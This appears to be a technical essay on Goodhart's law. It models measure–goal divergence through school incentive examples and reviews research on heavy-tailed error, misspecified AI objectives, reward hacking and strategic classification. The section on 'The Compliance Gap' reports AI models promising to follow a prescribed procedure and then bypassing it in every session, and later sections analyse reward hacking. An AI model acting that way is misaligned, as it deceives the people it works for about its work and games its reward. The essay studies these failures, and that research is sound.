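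El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated a search using a measure with a fixed error. A recommender system shows a user one item after another and asks each time whether the next should have more or less of some quality. The user's answers drift towards whatever the system has already shown. The goal is the user's satisfaction, calculated with the correct drift, and the measure is the same calculation with the drift underestimated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 versions of the recommender and found a correlation of 0.8 between goal and measure. The version with the highest score on the measure, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while another version scored 56,539 on the goal. Nothing in the calculation is random, so repeating the evaluation would pick the same bad version again. No agent was trying to beat the measure. El-Mhamdi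 and Hoang consider the example suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real systems.

### How heavy tails make the loss severe

With fresh, independent error, the loss depends on how often the error is extreme. Very large errors practically never happen under a bell curve, but heavy-tailed error produces them occasionally, which is often enough to matter. In a power law, one kind of heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error falls only as a fixed power of its size. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, doubling the size of an error makes it only about six times rarer.

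One analysis assumes that the error is independent of the goal and works out how the goal's value changes as the principal selects a smaller and smaller top group.

| Error | Goal | Expected goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | Between 0 and 1 | Rises, then stays level |
| Power law | Between 0 and 1 | Rises, then falls back to the average of all cases |
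| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail than the error | Keeps rising, with the measure a very good guide at the top |

The third row is the surprising one. Suppose the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the principal accepts only scores of 10 or more, so that every case needs a large error to pass. When errors follow a power law, cases that need a larger error to pass also exceed the threshold by more on average. With the same example distribution, cases with a goal of 1 need an error of at least 9, and those that pass score 16 on average. Cases with a goal of 0 need an error of at least 10, and those that pass average about 16.7. Among accepted cases, higher scores therefore go with slightly worse results. As the threshold rises further, the goal has almost no effect on which cases pass, so the accepted cases come to have about the same goal values as the rest.

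El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective a principal should be when error is heavy-tailed. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top half of cases may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If error is instead normally distributed, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 remains a good guide, by their formula, until the principal selects about one case in fifty billion.

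The rough limit depends heavily on the goal having a ceiling. In another example, the goal also follows a power law, but with a lighter tail than the error. The rough limit would be one case in 256, but stricter selection starts to do harm only at around one in four million.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more general versions of these results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If independent error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the expected goal returns to its overall average as the threshold rises. If the tail of the error is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal rises without limit. The scores they sampled from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too.

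Independent error can cancel the benefit of selection, but it can't make the chosen schools worse than average in expectation. Given the same luck, a better school is at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one, so the district can expect to do at least as well as it would by drawing schools by lottery. In these cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's "strong" Goodhart effect, where over-optimizing harms the goal, means that stricter selection does worse than milder selection.

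That protection disappears if the error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, first consider a goal and an error that both follow bell curves but may be related. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error (not the incentive strength here) and c their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. With both averages set to zero, the expected goal of the cases above a high threshold m is about

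m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If the variances are equal and c is zero, the fraction is one half, as in the first school example. The formula also covers the perfect arithmetic test that omits science. The error there is the missing science with a minus sign, so it is negatively related to total learning, and the fraction is exactly 1.

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light, but they assume that the goal varies more than the error. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. For example, it is −0.25 when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, so the expected goal falls as the threshold rises. Such a measure is negatively correlated with the goal from the start, and a principal with any outside check would probably notice.

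The failure is harder to spot in the heavy-tailed example, where the goal has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and the cases with the lowest goal values tend to have the largest errors. In a comparable district, the schools that teach least would also have the most erratic scores. As the district raises its threshold, those schools come to fill the top of the list, and expected learning there falls towards zero.

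The expected goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, which reverses the usual pattern. With a threshold of 100 and a minimum error of 1, the expected goal is about one ten-thousandth if the power in the error's distribution is 3, and about one millionth if it is 4. When huge errors are rarer, they are likely only in cases with an even lower goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that if the goal has no lower limit, this kind of error can drive it down indefinitely, even if the error averages zero at every level of the goal.

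### Is the "compliance gap" regressional?

Some recent work uses the regressional label for failures in which noise plays little part. In *The Compliance Gap*, a May 2026 preprint, Shin studied whether AI systems follow instructions about how to do a task. A typical instruction was to open each file individually, without scripts. Shin gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, sets of fifty files and a tool that could process many files at once. In sixty sessions with the default wording, no model read the files one by one. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and then bypassed it each time.

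Shin attributes this mainly to training on human feedback, which rewards the written answers people prefer. Raters see the text but not the log of what the model did, and Shin calls the result regressional Goodhart.

The theorem behind this claim contains no noise. It assumes that the reward depends only on the text and the user's benefit depends on the behaviour, so two models can earn the same reward while one benefits the user more. In the linear model, reading the files individually has a positive entry in f and a zero in g, so the measure is distorted because it omits a valuable part of the work. Shin seems to recognise the pattern, writing in the same paper that the results match Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction about tasks that compete for effort.

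The theorem doesn't explain why models would skip the procedure. If following it and skipping it earn the same reward, a model could just as well follow it. Selecting on a measure that omits an independent component leaves that component at its average, and there is no obvious reason for that average to be zero. Shin's proof infers from the existence of a better model that models will promise more than they do. That inference needs a further assumption, such as that following the procedure takes extra effort.

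The experiments suggest that it is. When Shin removed the tools for delegating the work, average compliance across three models rose from 0% to 74.7%. Two models reached 100%, but Llama 3.3 reached only 24%. We would expect a rise if an easier route had been displacing the slow one. Compliance also varied by task: models recorded their reasons for each decision in 97% of sessions, but followed an instruction to mask personal data before analysing it in only 4%, even though that task offered no batch tool. Shin argues that training rewards detailed explanations but not doing steps in order. That fits the pattern, but Shin inferred the reward from the behaviour and didn't measure it.

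The failure is also too consistent to be random noise that changes from session to session. Shin varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and compliance was 0% in all 45 sessions. When an added line told the models not to read the files in a batch, compliance reached at least 90% in four of the six models.

Skipping the procedure is therefore best classified as neglect. Promising to follow it may be manipulation, if raters reward the promise and it doesn't help the user. More ratings of the same text would reduce the noise in the reward but wouldn't show the rater which files the model had opened. A trainer who wants the procedure followed would have to include the tool log in the score.

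## Extremal Goodhart: neglect that turns harmful at high values of the measure

Extremal Goodhart appears only near the top of the measure's range, whereas measurement error affects high and low scores alike. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the variant into two subtypes.

In the subtype called model insufficiency, the relationship is the same everywhere, but the principal uses a simplified version of it. In machine learning, for example, a designer may fit a straight line to data that follow a curve. The line is nearly right where the data lie, because the terms it leaves out are small there. Selecting for high scores then moves the cases into a region where those terms are large.

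The other subtype is a change of regime, in which the relationship itself switches at some score t:

- goal = measure + c₁, for scores up to t
- goal = measure + c₂, for scores above t

A principal who knows c₁ exactly can still be wrong about every case above t. More data from the ordinary range might reveal a curve the principal had missed, but would give no information about c₂.

The economists' linear model cannot produce either subtype, because it lacks the curve or kink needed for value to rise at first and then fall. The agent chooses a = b × g, so the value is b(f·g) and the measure averages b(g·g). Both grow in proportion to b, and the angle between f and g is the same at every incentive strength. The surplus does fall once b passes b*, but only because effort becomes too costly. Under this model, a district that tried a small bonus and saw pupils learn more could be certain that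 a large bonus would make them learn more still.

### When the neglected work makes the measured work useful

A science teacher has ten hours a week to divide between x hours of theory, which the test covers, and y hours of laboratory work, which it doesn't. Theory and laboratory work make each other more useful, and neither has any value alone. Suppose the value to the district is √(xy) and the test score is x.

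| Theory, x (the measure) | Laboratory work, y | Value, √(xy) | Worth of a little more theory | Worth of a little more laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no upper limit |

The last two columns give the value per hour of adding a little of one kind of work while the other stays fixed. A teacher without a bonus might spend two hours of the week on theory, and stronger incentives increase that time. The measure and the goal both rise until theory takes up half the week. After that, the measure keeps rising but the goal falls.

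Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, B₁ − k × B₂, gives the net effect of each shift. Every hour of theory displaces an hour of laboratory work, so k is 1, and the net effect is 0.75 at two hours, zero at five and −1.33 at nine. The angle between value and measure also grows from 14 degrees at two hours to 84 degrees at nine.

A district that had seen teachers spend only one to four hours on theory would have found values of 3, 4, 4.6 and 4.9. The best-fitting straight line through those points predicts a value of 8.8 at ten hours, but the true value there is 0. The error is due to model insufficiency, since √(xy) holds throughout and the district's line is too simple.

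The failure is neglect throughout, because the teacher only moves hours from one useful kind of lesson to another. But the last row also meets our definition of manipulation, because without laboratory work, theory lessons raise the score and add nothing to the goal, even though they are no different from the lessons that were useful at two hours.

### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a much more general result of this kind. They describe the world as a list of attributes that a person cares about, and give a robot (their word for any AI agent) an objective that mentions only some of them. They assume that:

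- the person always prefers more of each attribute;
- more of any attribute uses up a limited resource;
- each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall;
- the robot keeps changing the world until its objective is as high as it can go, or rises without limit.

Under these assumptions, if the world reaches a stable state, every attribute omitted from the objective ends up at its minimum. As long as one of them is above its minimum, the robot can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this outcome isn't necessarily bad.

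Their main theorem shows that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot will eventually bring utility below any given level, whichever attributes the objective mentions. The theorem holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

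The condition fails, for example, when two attributes trade off one for one and the first is always worth twice as much as the second. An objective that mentions only the first then need never do harm, provided the robot wastes nothing, because every swap of the second for the first is a gain. Harm sets in when swaps that are worthwhile at first become less so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two causes. As an attribute increases, each additional unit may be worth less, or it may require giving up more of the others.

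They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. If the system shifts resources evenly, utility rises to 20 when all four reach 5, then falls to 14.1 by the time the system stops, at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0.

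The users in this example end up worse off than they began, but the loss is limited. Pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, because the square of a negative number is positive, so the system has no reason to do it. The theorem's unlimited losses require attributes that can keep getting worse and keep freeing resources as they do. A NeurIPS reviewer (2020) of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* summarized the theorem roughly as the claim that an optimal agent performs arbitrarily poorly if the space contains an arbitrarily poor area. That summary makes the theorem sound less surprising than it is, because the theorem also shows that choosing carefully which attributes to mention can't prevent the loss.

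Every attribute in the robot's objective is something the person wants more of, so any action that raises the measure also adds something of value. The model therefore excludes manipulation by assumption, and all the harm in it comes from neglect. For this reason, the theorem is not evidence about AI systems that tamper with their scores.

How far the result applies to real systems is also open to question. The meta-review from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, lists concerns about its relevance to current settings and the transparency of its conditions. The theorem describes what happens in the limit and gives no estimate of how much optimization it takes to get there. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) sets out conditions that a model must meet before it can inform arguments that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would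 lead to human extinction. One condition is that the things people care about can't be basic building blocks of the model, because part of the argument is that such things are hard to specify. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's attributes are building blocks of this kind, so their model is weak evidence about extinction, though it is a good account of how neglect turns harmful.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also look for ways to keep the benefits of optimization. One is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. This is hard because the robot would have to avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. The science teacher, for example, would have to keep eight hours of laboratory work, which leaves no room for more theory.

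The alternative is to keep changing the objective so that it always mentions the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. The district would reward theory until it took up five hours and then stop. If the robot wastes nothing, acts slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere when they change its objective, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell guarantee an improvement on the starting point, but not the best outcome. To guarantee the best outcome, they need both this constant revision and a robot that leaves the unmentioned attributes alone.

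### Manipulation that starts at a threshold

A measure can also fail at high values because the agent begins to do something it didn't do before. Suppose each unit of honest effort adds 1 to both the goal and the measure, and a units cost the agent a²/2. The agent can also fake up to 5 units of results. Each faked unit adds 1 to the measure and nothing to the goal, and costs the agent 2.

At an incentive strength of 1.9, faking a unit costs the agent more than it earns. The agent supplies 1.9 units of honest effort, and both the measure and the goal are 1.9. At 2.1, faking a unit earns more than it costs, so the agent fakes all 5 units and supplies 2.1 units of honest effort. The measure rises to 7.1, but the goal rises only to 2.1.

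This is Manheim and Garrabrant's change of regime, with c₁ equal to 0 and c₂ equal to −5. A principal who had studied every case below the threshold would have found the measure perfect. The linear model can't produce such a jump because the first bit of any action costs almost nothing, so the agent tampers a little at even the lowest incentive strength and steadily more as the incentive grows. If tampering has a constant cost per unit, or a fixed cost such as finding an accomplice, the agent stays honest until the incentive is strong enough. Wang and Huang conjecture that AI agents also have a threshold, but that it depends on how capable the agent is.

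In this example, the goal rises slightly, from 1.9 to 2.1, rather than falling, because faking takes no time away from honest work. But the faking misleads the principal about how much has been achieved, and it costs the agent 10 units without helping anybody.

A principal who counted the agent's costs would stop at b = 1, where the surplus peaks at 0.5, and would never reach the threshold. But if faking cost only 0.5 per unit, the principal would have to keep b just under 0.5 to prevent it, and the surplus would be about 0.375. The possibility of faking would then weaken the incentive for honest work, even though nobody faked anything.

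### An instrument outside its range

In Manheim and Garrabrant's wind-gauge example, nobody changes their effort. Suppose the gauge is accurate up to 40 metres per second and shows 40 for anything stronger. A planner who uses it to rank sites by risk of storm damage will treat a site with winds of 60 as no more dangerous than one with winds of 40.

The other example concerns wind speed, which varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, where the ground affects airflow. A planner who has correctly learned the first relationship will go wrong by applying it higher up, even if the instrument works perfectly.

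No agent's actions are misdirected in either example, so neither is neglect or manipulation. Extremal Goodhart, like regressional Goodhart, therefore includes failures that the economic scheme does not cover.

An instrument with a limited range can still lead to neglect once someone's pay depends on it. On a test marked out of 100, a teacher whose pupils already score 100 earns nothing extra by teaching them more. Extra lessons for them still have a positive entry in f, but their entry in g has dropped to zero.

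All these failures can look alike to an outside analyst, who sees a measure that tracked the goal in ordinary cases but stopped doing so at high values. Heavy-tailed error, as in the examples from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, can produce the same pattern even if nobody changes their behaviour.

### Reversals caused by the limits on what an agent can do

A fixed limit on the agent's actions is enough to produce a reversal, even if every other relationship is a straight line. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this to explain why training an AI system on an imperfect reward often helps at first and then does harm. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns to choose those that bring more reward. The paper describes the system's behaviour by listing how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for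 less. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that action in that situation, then adding up the results, gives the total reward.

This has the same form as value = f·a and measure = g·a. The true reward corresponds to f and the reward used in training (the proxy) to g, with an angle between them. Karwowski and colleagues first remove the differences between the two rewards that no behaviour could affect. Their set-up uses constraints instead of a cost of effort. A system can't take an action a negative number of times, and it can only act in situations that its earlier actions lead to.

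The science teacher example can show the effect of a limit on hours. Suppose an hour of theory is now worth 1 to the district and an hour of laboratory work 2, with no interaction between them, while the test gives theory a weight of 2 and laboratory work a weight of 1. Then f = (1, 2) and g = (2, 1), and the angle between them is 37 degrees. With the usual cost of effort and no limit on hours, the value is 4b, which never falls as b rises. The case to compare is a week limited to ten hours.

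| Incentive strength, b | Theory | Laboratory work | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

Up to b = 3.3, the teacher has spare time and adds hours of both theory and laboratory work. Above that, the week is full, so the teacher can raise the score only by replacing laboratory work with theory. This swap lowers the value, even though the angle between f and g hasn't changed.

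A training run can hit many such walls, and each one turns it in a new direction that may reduce the true reward. The risk is higher when the proxy and true rewards are further apart. It also grows as training goes on, because each new direction raises the proxy less steeply than the one before.

To find out how common reversals are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments of four types, including grids in which the system has to reach a corner and grids with a cliff it can fall off. For each environment they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in varying proportions to make ten proxies. They controlled how hard the system optimized by making its choices more or less random.

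The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Karwowski and colleagues call this common but not universal, which seems fair, although the percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, and a designer doesn't pick a reward at random. They also counted any drop, however small, and small drops were much more frequent than large ones. In a further set of random environments, wider angles went with larger drops, consistent with their explanation, but the angle accounted for only about 8% of the variation. The positions of the walls also matter, and the angle doesn't measure them.

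If the designer knows that the angle is at most θ, they can track how much proxy reward the system gains per unit of change in its behaviour, as a fraction of the steepest possible gain, and stop when this fraction falls below sin θ. For the teacher, the fraction is 1 until the week is full, then falls to 0.32 along the wall, which is below sin 37° = 0.6. Under this rule, the teacher stops at b = 3.3, where the value is highest.

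The rule is designed to prevent a drop for every true reward within the angle, so it often stops too early. A district that cared only about theory would also be within 37 degrees of this test, and if it stopped at the same point, it would lose a third of the theory it could have had. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but the average loss of true reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the environment type. If θ is set too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues recommend early stopping mainly where avoiding a reversal is essential.

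Later work has looked for protection with fewer drawbacks. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that penalizing the system during training for moving away from an existing base policy's pattern of actions can prevent reward hacking and still raise the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the system on a worst-case reward instead of the proxy, and uses a second trained model to estimate the action frequencies this requires. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the papers by Karwowski and by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell as work on making misspecified objectives safer by limiting optimization.

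A proxy that closely matches the true reward may offer less protection than the angle between them suggests. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that receives a large reward for reaching its real goal but must then wait a very long time before it can reach it again. If the proxy also gives a small reward for a useful intermediate step, the agent gets the highest average score by staying at that step instead of going on to the goal. Staying there raises the measure but adds no true reward, so this small error in the proxy leads to manipulation.

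Karwowski and colleagues' geometry doesn't separate distortion from manipulation either. In the example of the teacher with the ten-hour week, the action that the test weights at 2 could be altering answer sheets, which is worth nothing to the district, and the other could be real teaching, worth 1 an hour. The teacher would make the same choices and earn the same scores as before at every incentive strength. The value to the district would rise to 3.3 when the week fills up and then fall to 0, so the reversal would come at the same point, but the teacher would now be committing fraud. "Extremal" describes when a failure appears, not what the agent does to cause it, so Demski and Garrabrant's suggestion that wireheading might be extremal is compatible with calling it manipulation.

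## Causal Goodhart: actions that raise the measure but not the goal

In the economists' model, f lists the effects of actions on the goal and g lists their effects on the measure, so distortion is a causal idea. A correlation between measure and goal shows only whether the cases that rank high on one also rank high on the other.

### Why a good predictor can be a bad incentive

The two can come apart completely. Suppose pupils' learning and test scores both depend on home background, but otherwise have different causes:

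- learning = background + teaching
- score = background + practice with past papers

If every school does the same amount of teaching and practice, all the differences between schools come from background, and scores correlate perfectly with learning. A district that picks schools by their scores then makes no mistakes. But teachers can't change pupils' backgrounds and can only teach or hand out past papers. Teaching raises only learning and practice raises only scores, so f = (1, 0), g = (0, 1), and the angle between them is 90 degrees. If the district pays for scores, teachers will hand out past papers and pupils won't learn any more than before.

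The reverse can happen too. Let A and B be unrelated influences that teachers can't control:

- learning = teaching + A
- score = teaching + B

If all schools again teach the same amount, scores are uncorrelated with learning, so the test can't help anyone pick a school. But because f and g are identical, the test is still a perfect basis for pay as long as teachers don't mind the risk.

To decide whether to attach a bonus to a test, a district therefore needs to know how scores and learning would each change if people acted differently. It can't find this out by checking how well past scores tracked learning.

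### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variant rests on the same point, except that the principal is the one who acts. They draw three small graphs, with arrows from causes to effects, and ask what happens when the principal sets one of the variables directly.

In one graph, a shared cause, X, has arrows to both the goal and the measure, and the principal sets X as high as possible. Suppose X is attendance, which contributes a variance of 100 to both learning and scores across schools, while unrelated influences add 25 to each. The correlation is 0.8, and a school that scores 10 points above average can be expected to be 8 points above average in learning. The district then provides buses and raises attendance to its maximum at every school. Learning and scores both rise. But only the unrelated influences still vary between schools, so the correlation falls to zero,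 and a school that scores 10 points above average can now be expected to have average learning.

This is a Goodhart effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, but it is neither neglect nor manipulation. Attendance has a positive entry in both f and g, and the pupils are better off. The district loses only if it keeps relying on the scores, for instance to choose schools or decide where to spend more.

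The classification depends on the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, training pupils in test-taking counts as a shared-cause intervention because the skill helps with both of the tests they consider. If the goal is learning, the skill does not affect it, and the training is manipulation.

A correlation can also vanish when nobody intervenes. If the district leaves attendance unchanged but looks only at schools where it is already the same, their scores give no information about learning, just as after the buses. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an ignored shared cause and say it resembles extremal Goodhart, because selection has moved the district into a different regime.

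In the graph for an *intermediary*, the arrows run from the goal to X and from X to the measure. Suppose pupils who have learned more write longer essays, and examiners give longer essays higher marks. If a school makes every pupil fill four pages, marks go up without pupils learning more, and length no longer reflects learning. Padding doesn't affect the goal (a zero in f) but raises the measure (a positive entry in g), so it meets the economists' definition of manipulation, even though the school broke no rule and may not have meant to mislead anyone. If the padding takes time from lessons, the school is also neglecting valuable work.

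Whether raising a measure also raises the goal depends on the direction of causation. Manheim and Garrabrant also mention a measure that causes the goal, with the example of height affecting wind speed. A planner who puts a turbine on a taller tower gets more wind.

The remaining intervention changes only the measure itself, so it makes no difference how the goal was related to X. A teacher who changes grades does this. Manheim and Garrabrant call this subtype "metric manipulation", but they classify it as causal Goodhart because they assume that the teacher is the principal.

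The simplest mapping, under which causal failures are distortion and only adversarial ones are manipulation, fails here. One of the three causal interventions is plainly manipulation, another usually is, and the third is neither distortion nor manipulation. One could keep the mapping by counting manipulation as a special case of distortion, which it is in the linear model. But then every failure caused by an agent's effort would count as distortion, and the mapping would no longer help anyone choose a remedy.

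A principal may spoil its own measure, often because it is also somebody else's agent. A school district, for example, may ease the marking so that its figures look better to the education ministry. But a teacher may also raise weak pupils' marks to encourage them, and find at the end of the year that the marks no longer show who needs help. Weaker incentives would not prevent the teacher's case, since nobody's pay depended on the marks.

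Manipulation also does not always destroy information. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, manipulation sets the measure to a fixed value, which removes all differences between pupils' marks. If the teacher instead adds ten points to every mark, the marks overstate learning but still rank the pupils in the same order.

### Gaming and improvement on a causal graph

Strategic classification, a branch of computer science, studies people who change their behaviour because an algorithm will judge them. Early work mostly tried to make the algorithm robust to such changes. *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes gaming as using methods that give people an unintended advantage without being dishonest or against the rules. But people also respond to an assessment by getting better at what it assesses, and an algorithm that resists every response discourages that improvement too.

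*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses causal graphs to distinguish actions that improve the goal from actions that only raise the measure. Its example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, an applicant who contributes more to get the job becomes a better engineer. If instead being a skilled engineer leads people to contribute more, the extra contributions raise the applicant's score but not their skill. The company's past data could look the same in both cases.

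They assume that each person makes whatever changes bring the highest score after subtracting the cost of those changes. Improvement is the average true quality after people respond, minus the average before. They say the classifier (the rule that produces the scores) incentivizes improvement if this difference is positive, and gaming if it is zero or negative.

A tempting shortcut is to check whether the classifier uses only features that cause quality. Miller and colleagues show that this doesn't work. In their counterexample, study raises skill and skill raises a test result, and the classifier looks only at the test result, which has no effect on skill. A person can change the amount of study, by u, and can also change the result directly, by v, at a cost of

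½(C₁₁u² + 2C₁₂uv + C₂₂v²)

where C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. The number C₁₂ is negative if the two changes are cheaper to make together than apart. Skill changes by the same amount as study.

| C₁₁ | C₁₂ | C₂₂ | Change in study | Change in test result | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

The graph and the classifier are the same in all three rows, but people ignore their studies in the first, study more in the second and study less in the third. Miller and colleagues point out that the second row depends on what Holmstrom and Milgrom call complementarity between tasks. So to predict gaming, one needs to know both the causal graph and how hard each change is to make.

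Their formal definition of incentivizing improvement does not match the economic categories of distortion and manipulation, because it adds up the effects of everything a person does. The supervised arithmetic test and the unsupervised full test each lose the district half of the best possible surplus. Both would count as incentivizing improvement, because they raise the value of the teacher's work from 0 to 1. But the teacher drops science altogether under the arithmetic test, and puts more effort into tampering than into either subject under the full test.

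The definition is more useful when applied to one action at a time, by asking what the pupils would have learned if the teacher had taken that action and changed nothing else. The answer gives the action's entry in f. Causal graphs are therefore a way to work out these entries, which economists usually take as given.

### Does designing for improvement require causal inference?

Miller and colleagues also prove that any procedure that reliably designs classifiers to incentivize improvement could be used to discover causes. Suppose we know which variables in a graph are directly linked but not which way the arrows point. For a linked pair V and W, the proof treats W as the quality to improve. It assumes that changing V takes no effort and that any other change takes so much effort that nobody would attempt it. If V causes W, the procedure finds a classifier that incentivizes improving W. If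 W causes V, no change to V can improve W, so the procedure reports failure. Repeating this for each link gives the direction of every arrow.

Observational data generally can't settle the direction of every arrow, so the procedure must get that information from somewhere else.

The proof assumes that the graph has no loops and that the unmodelled influences on different variables are independent. It also assumes that whenever V causes W, some change to V would raise W on average. This last assumption holds in a broad class of models where each variable equals a function of its causes plus independent noise. It fails if, for example, W is V multiplied by noise that averages zero, because V then affects how widely W varies but not its average.

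The theorem applies only to a procedure that works for every choice of quality and cost and can detect when to give up. A designer with a single problem might find a good scheme by luck, and a district that already knows attendance helps pupils learn has the causal knowledge it needs to design one. Miller and colleagues say that their results are not hardness results, because a designer can run experiments.

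People's responses to a scoring rule can serve as an experiment. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020), the decision-maker doesn't know at first which features affect the outcome and uses people's strategic behaviour to find out. If applicants start contributing more to open-source projects and don't become better engineers, the company has some evidence that contributing doesn't improve engineering skill. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) mentions a related approach that treats published classifiers as instruments, meaning outside changes that shift one variable and so reveal its effect on another. It notes that this work is limited to regression, which predicts a quantity rather than a class.

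Causal knowledge isn't always enough either. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) characterizes the linear classifiers that lead people to put effort where the principal wants it, and reports that finding one can be computationally difficult even when everyone has complete information. It also examines cases where people know only part of the causal graph or of the classifier, as most applicants would.

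### Which kinds of effort a score can induce

An evaluator who knows all the causes may still have no scoring rule that produces the right behaviour. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when such a rule exists. In their model, the evaluator combines several observed features, such as a test mark and a homework mark, into one score, and the agent divides a fixed amount of effort to maximise that score.

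In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and an hour of study adds 2 to each. If the grade depends only on the test, a student who wants to raise it quickly will cheat. But if the test and the homework each count for half, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Studying raises the grade fastest as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of it.

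If an hour of study adds only 1 point to each mark, no weighting of the two marks will get the student to study. The student can get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and use the other 20 minutes to raise them further. Any other grading scheme that rewards higher marks will fail for the same reason.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. If the agent can't produce the same features with less effort by switching to other actions, some rule induces the desired effort, and a weighted sum of the features is enough. Whether such a rule exists doesn't depend on how many hours the agent has or how quickly returns diminish, although the right weights depend on both.

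The result holds whether the unwanted action is fraud or useful work that the evaluator values less, so the substitution test, like the angle between f and g, covers both manipulation and neglect. It also suggests a remedy for manipulation that requires neither detection nor punishment. Cheating is as easy as before and still raises the test mark faster than studying, but studying raises both marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a review platform that ranks restaurants by ratings and by number of customers. An owner can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food improves both measures.

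The remedy can stop cheating entirely because each hour of effort is equally burdensome to the agent, who therefore spends every hour on the action with the highest reward per hour. If effort were instead as burdensome as the linear model assumes, the student would cheat a little under any grading scheme that counted the test, just as the teacher kept tampering after the district added a supervised science test.

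The evaluator also has to know how much each action adds to each feature and which actions are worth having. Miller and colleagues point out that this is already causal knowledge, and it can be hard to get right in practice. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks, who studied a tool for scoring risk in the child welfare system. The score counts a family's past use of public services, including food stamps, so parents may avoid those services for fear of being labelled high-risk. Going without food stamps lowers the score but presumably doesn't make a child safer, and may well do harm.

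### Models fitted before anyone responds

A model that is accurate on every case in its data can still go wrong once people know it will be used to judge them. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) considers a statistician who fits a prediction model to clean historical data and publishes it. The next group of people can alter the inputs at a cost, and each wants as high a prediction as possible. The paper assumes that altering the inputs never changes the real outcome, so every alteration is manipulation.

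Suppose the model predicts 10 + 2x, and raising x by a units costs 2a². Each person raises x by 0.5, because raising it further would cost more than it gained. Every prediction is then 1 point too high. The statistician can fix this by publishing 9 + 2x. People still manipulate x as much as before because the slope is the same, but the predictions are as accurate as they would be without manipulation.

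This is manipulation without a Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. Everyone's x rises by the same amount, so the relationship between x and the outcome doesn't weaken. Each person still spends 0.5 on manipulation and gains nothing, but anyone who refused would get a prediction 1 point too low. Hennessy and Goodhart describe people as trapped in manipulation that is both wasteful and futile. The statistician has no reason to mind, because others bear the loss.

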